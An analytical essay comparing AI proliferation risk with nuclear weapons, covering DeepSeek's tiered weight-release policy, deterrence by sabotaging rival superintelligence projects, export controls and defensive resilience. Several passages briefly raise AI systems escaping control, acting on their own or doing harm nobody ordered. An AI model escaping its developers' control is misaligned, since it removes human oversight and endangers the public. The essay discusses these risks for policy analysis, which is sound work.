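A bigger nuclear arsenal can kill more people, though not proportionally more. The harm from AI may depend less on how many systems exist than on whether any of them has a particular ability, such as guiding a novice through making a dangerous virus. A single model with that ability might be enough to create the danger.

Who poses the danger depends on how capable an AI system must be to cause a catastrophe. If only the largest systems could do it, as with a superintelligence able to locate a rival's submarines, the danger would come from the leaders. Toner treats attacks on power grids and engineered diseases differently, calling them fixed-capability targets. The skill they require stays the same while the cost of reaching it falls, so latecomers eventually get there.

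DeepSeek's new policy on publishing model weights shows how awkward this is in practice. Liu describes three tiers, which the company applies separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control:

- If a model is less capable than the best existing open-weight model, DeepSeek can publish it after safety tests.
- If it matches or beats the best open-weight model but not the best closed ones, it needs further analysis and the approval of the company's ethics committee.
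- If it matches or beats the best closed models, DeepSeek will publish it only if tests show a comfortable margin below the company's limits.

These tiers compare a model with its rivals rather than with a fixed level of danger. If another company published a model that could help a novice make a virus, a slightly weaker one from DeepSeek would drop into the lowest tier. This has some logic, because a second dangerous model adds less risk than the first. But if every developer followed the same rule, the least careful one would set the standard for all.

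The contrast with nuclear weapons is only partial. A state's first bomb matters more than its hundredth, and an arsenal that can survive a first strike is worth much more than one that cannot. Quantity also matters in AI, because an attacker with more chips can run more copies and attack more targets at once. This gives the leaders an advantage when harm grows with the size of the attack, as in a campaign against thousands of networks, but not when the weapon is an engineered disease that spreads by itself.

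### Deterrence without retaliation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the AI superpowers to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any bid for superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney identify seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and find none of them securely in place for AI.

| Condition for nuclear deterrence | Position with AI |
|---|---|
| Everyone recognises the act that triggers a response | Progress is gradual, with no step as obvious as a missile launch |
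| The victim can see the attack coming | A state could hide a project, or rivals could misjudge its power |
| The victim knows who attacked | An AI system could imitate another state's methods |
| The means of retaliation survive a first strike | Unknown |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Doubtful, since owners can rebuild data centres or move the work |
| Weapons do not act on their own | Advanced systems might |
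| Both sides understand all of this | Not yet |

They also doubt that a state would dare to carry out the sabotage. American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

Other critics focus on timing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals would struggle to observe each other's progress reliably. Any plan to interrupt a rival's project assumes that outsiders can detect the danger in time to prevent it, a point MIRI's *Refining MAIM* makes about an earlier proposal to bomb rogue data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better chips and methods would probably make any such arrangement temporary. It also says a long standoff could make misaligned systems more likely,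 partly because each side would want AI that strongly favoured it over its rivals.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the critics judge sabotage by the wrong standard. They argue that sabotage is meant to prevent a project from succeeding rather than to punish it afterwards, so it needs neither retaliation nor proof of who did it. They propose a fairly clear trigger for sabotage, a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research with no people involved, and expect the path from there to superintelligence to take months or years. They also argue that states would be tempted to sabotage each other in any race for superintelligence, and that agreed warnings and inspections would make this less dangerous.

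They are right that preventive sabotage does not need a second strike. But the second strike is also what allowed nuclear rivals to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts this into a formula. Suppose a state would gain V from disarming its enemy, the strike costs I, retaliation would cost D, and the strike has a probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal. The state breaks even when:

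V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With invented values of 1 for I and 1,000 for D, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success is worthwhile if the gain is above about 112. If the chance is only 1 per cent, the gain must be above 99,100. Submarines and scattered missiles keep π, the chance of success, low, so each side can hold back even when it is suspicious.

In the paper's model of an AI race, holding back brings no such safety. If the leader loses control of its system, the follower suffers the same catastrophe whether or not it raced, so the risk of disaster gives neither side a reason to wait. That conclusion depends on assuming that the follower's restraint does not make the leader more careful. A leader with nobody close behind could spend longer on safety, so the model probably overstates how rational racing is.

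Past sabotage is not very reassuring either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says mutual threats of sabotage may be the default outcome, and cites three precedents: Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear project, and cyberattacks on those of Iran and North Korea. Germany's project never produced a bomb, but North Korea has built nuclear weapons.

AI has no settled form of deterrence, which on balance adds to the danger from the leaders in AI, because their projects are the ones worth sabotaging. But Hendrycks and Khoja mention that Russia, with its weak AI industry, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. A country that is behind in AI can still be a nuclear superpower, so a race between American and Chinese companies could raise the risk of a war that neither the United States nor China started.

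Deterrence looks weaker still against small attackers. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that offensive cyber tools are cheap, easy to deny and especially useful to weaker states. Arms control is also hard to verify, because a state that reveals the software flaws it has found makes them useless for attacks. Both conditions shift risk towards latecomers.

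### Private companies and ordinary users

Only governments own nuclear warheads, and they have no use outside war. Private companies build most frontier AI and sell it to anyone from hospitals to students. Competition for customers gives the leading companies a reason to get as many people as possible to use their models, and to hurry even when their governments are on good terms.

Restrictions on AI can disrupt its civilian use. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It could do this because it ran the models itself, whereas no order could have recalled a model that people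 had already downloaded.

Kapoor and Narayanan object that such rules punish toolmakers and their customers for what a few attackers might do. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals could use it. It later relaxed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* goes further, arguing that restrictions on open-weight AI are currently a greater risk than the models themselves.

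Nuclear power is a partial counterexample, because it also has civilian users and relies on plants that can make bomb material. Inspectors have coped with this overlap for decades, but they have only had to watch a limited number of large sites.

Companies can also work with governments to slow the spread. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot made their latest models worse at hacking before releasing them, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its new flagship. The month before, China had proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack vital infrastructure. A researcher they quote warns that removing hacking material from training makes misuse harder but cannot eliminate it.

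### Stopping the spread or preparing for it

Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind the plan by Hendrycks and his co-authors to keep dangerous models from terrorists and rogue states. She agrees that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks easier, that some people would attempt them, and that no country is ready. But she thinks trying to block access permanently would require ever more surveillance and would fail anyway as costs fell.

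She would rather treat the lag between the best models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could use it to repair the software that runs power grids, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and improve outbreak detection. Delaying open releases or forecasting dangerous abilities earlier would lengthen the buffer.

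Suppose, to use invented numbers, that hospitals need 24 months to defend themselves against a new kind of attack, and that open-weight models acquire the ability five months after the leading models do. Hospitals would then be exposed for 19 months. If developers delayed open releases by another year, and tests gave three months' warning before the leading models had the ability, the exposure would fall to four months.

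*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling who develops AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor made resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, their main answer to catastrophic risk. Their later essay calls non-proliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, so one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat it. They point out that tools that outperform people at finding software flaws have been free to download for years, and that defenders have benefited from them more than attackers. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) makes a related case for defensive AI, which learns what normal activity looks like and responds to anything unusual.

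Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself against an attack in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, an AI safety researcher, calls that overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He says criminals can change their methods within a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its own.

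Papadatos has identified the weak point in the case for resilience. A buffer of four to seven months is no use to a hospital that takes years to replace its software. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little so far and is bad at the coordination required. Toner does not expect her approach to be enough if AI advances very quickly, and says it does not address loss of control at all.

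The two camps' positions overlap. Toner supports delaying the release of dangerous abilities, and Kapoor and Narayanan regard chip controls as a modest measure. They differ from Hendrycks and his co-authors mainly on whether governments should try to make the delay permanent and accept more intrusion to do it. The recent Chinese restraint suggests that a longer delay is achievable, partly because Chinese companies have published most of the strongest open-weight models, but it cannot undo the releases they have already made.

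Nuclear history makes non-proliferation look more useful for AI than it is. Governments had to keep the bomb scarce because no city can protect itself against one, whereas people can repair software and stockpile vaccines. Delaying the most dangerous models while defenders prepare is therefore a more promising way to deal with misuse than trying to keep them scarce. But where a developer might lose control of its own system, the problem is still how to restrain the leading developers, as it was with the superpowers.

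| Difference | Where it mainly moves risk | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Models spread in months | Latecomers | The leaders reach each ability first, and a few months can be a large lead |
| Anyone can copy published weights | Latecomers | A biological attack still needs materials, equipment and skill |
| Training the best models takes scarce chips | Leaders | Older abilities soon run on cheap hardware |
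| A system could do harm that nobody ordered | Leaders | Copies run by others could also escape control |
| Harm may depend on crossing a threshold | Leaders if only the largest systems can cross it, otherwise latecomers | An attacker with more chips can still do more damage |
| No settled form of deterrence between states | Leaders | Preventive sabotage needs no retaliation, and a weaker state might start the war |
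| Cyberattacks are cheap and easy to deny | Latecomers | Defenders can use the same tools |
| Private companies compete to build the best models | Leaders | Companies can hold back dangerous abilities |
| AI has many civilian uses | Latecomers | A company can cut off users of any model it runs itself |
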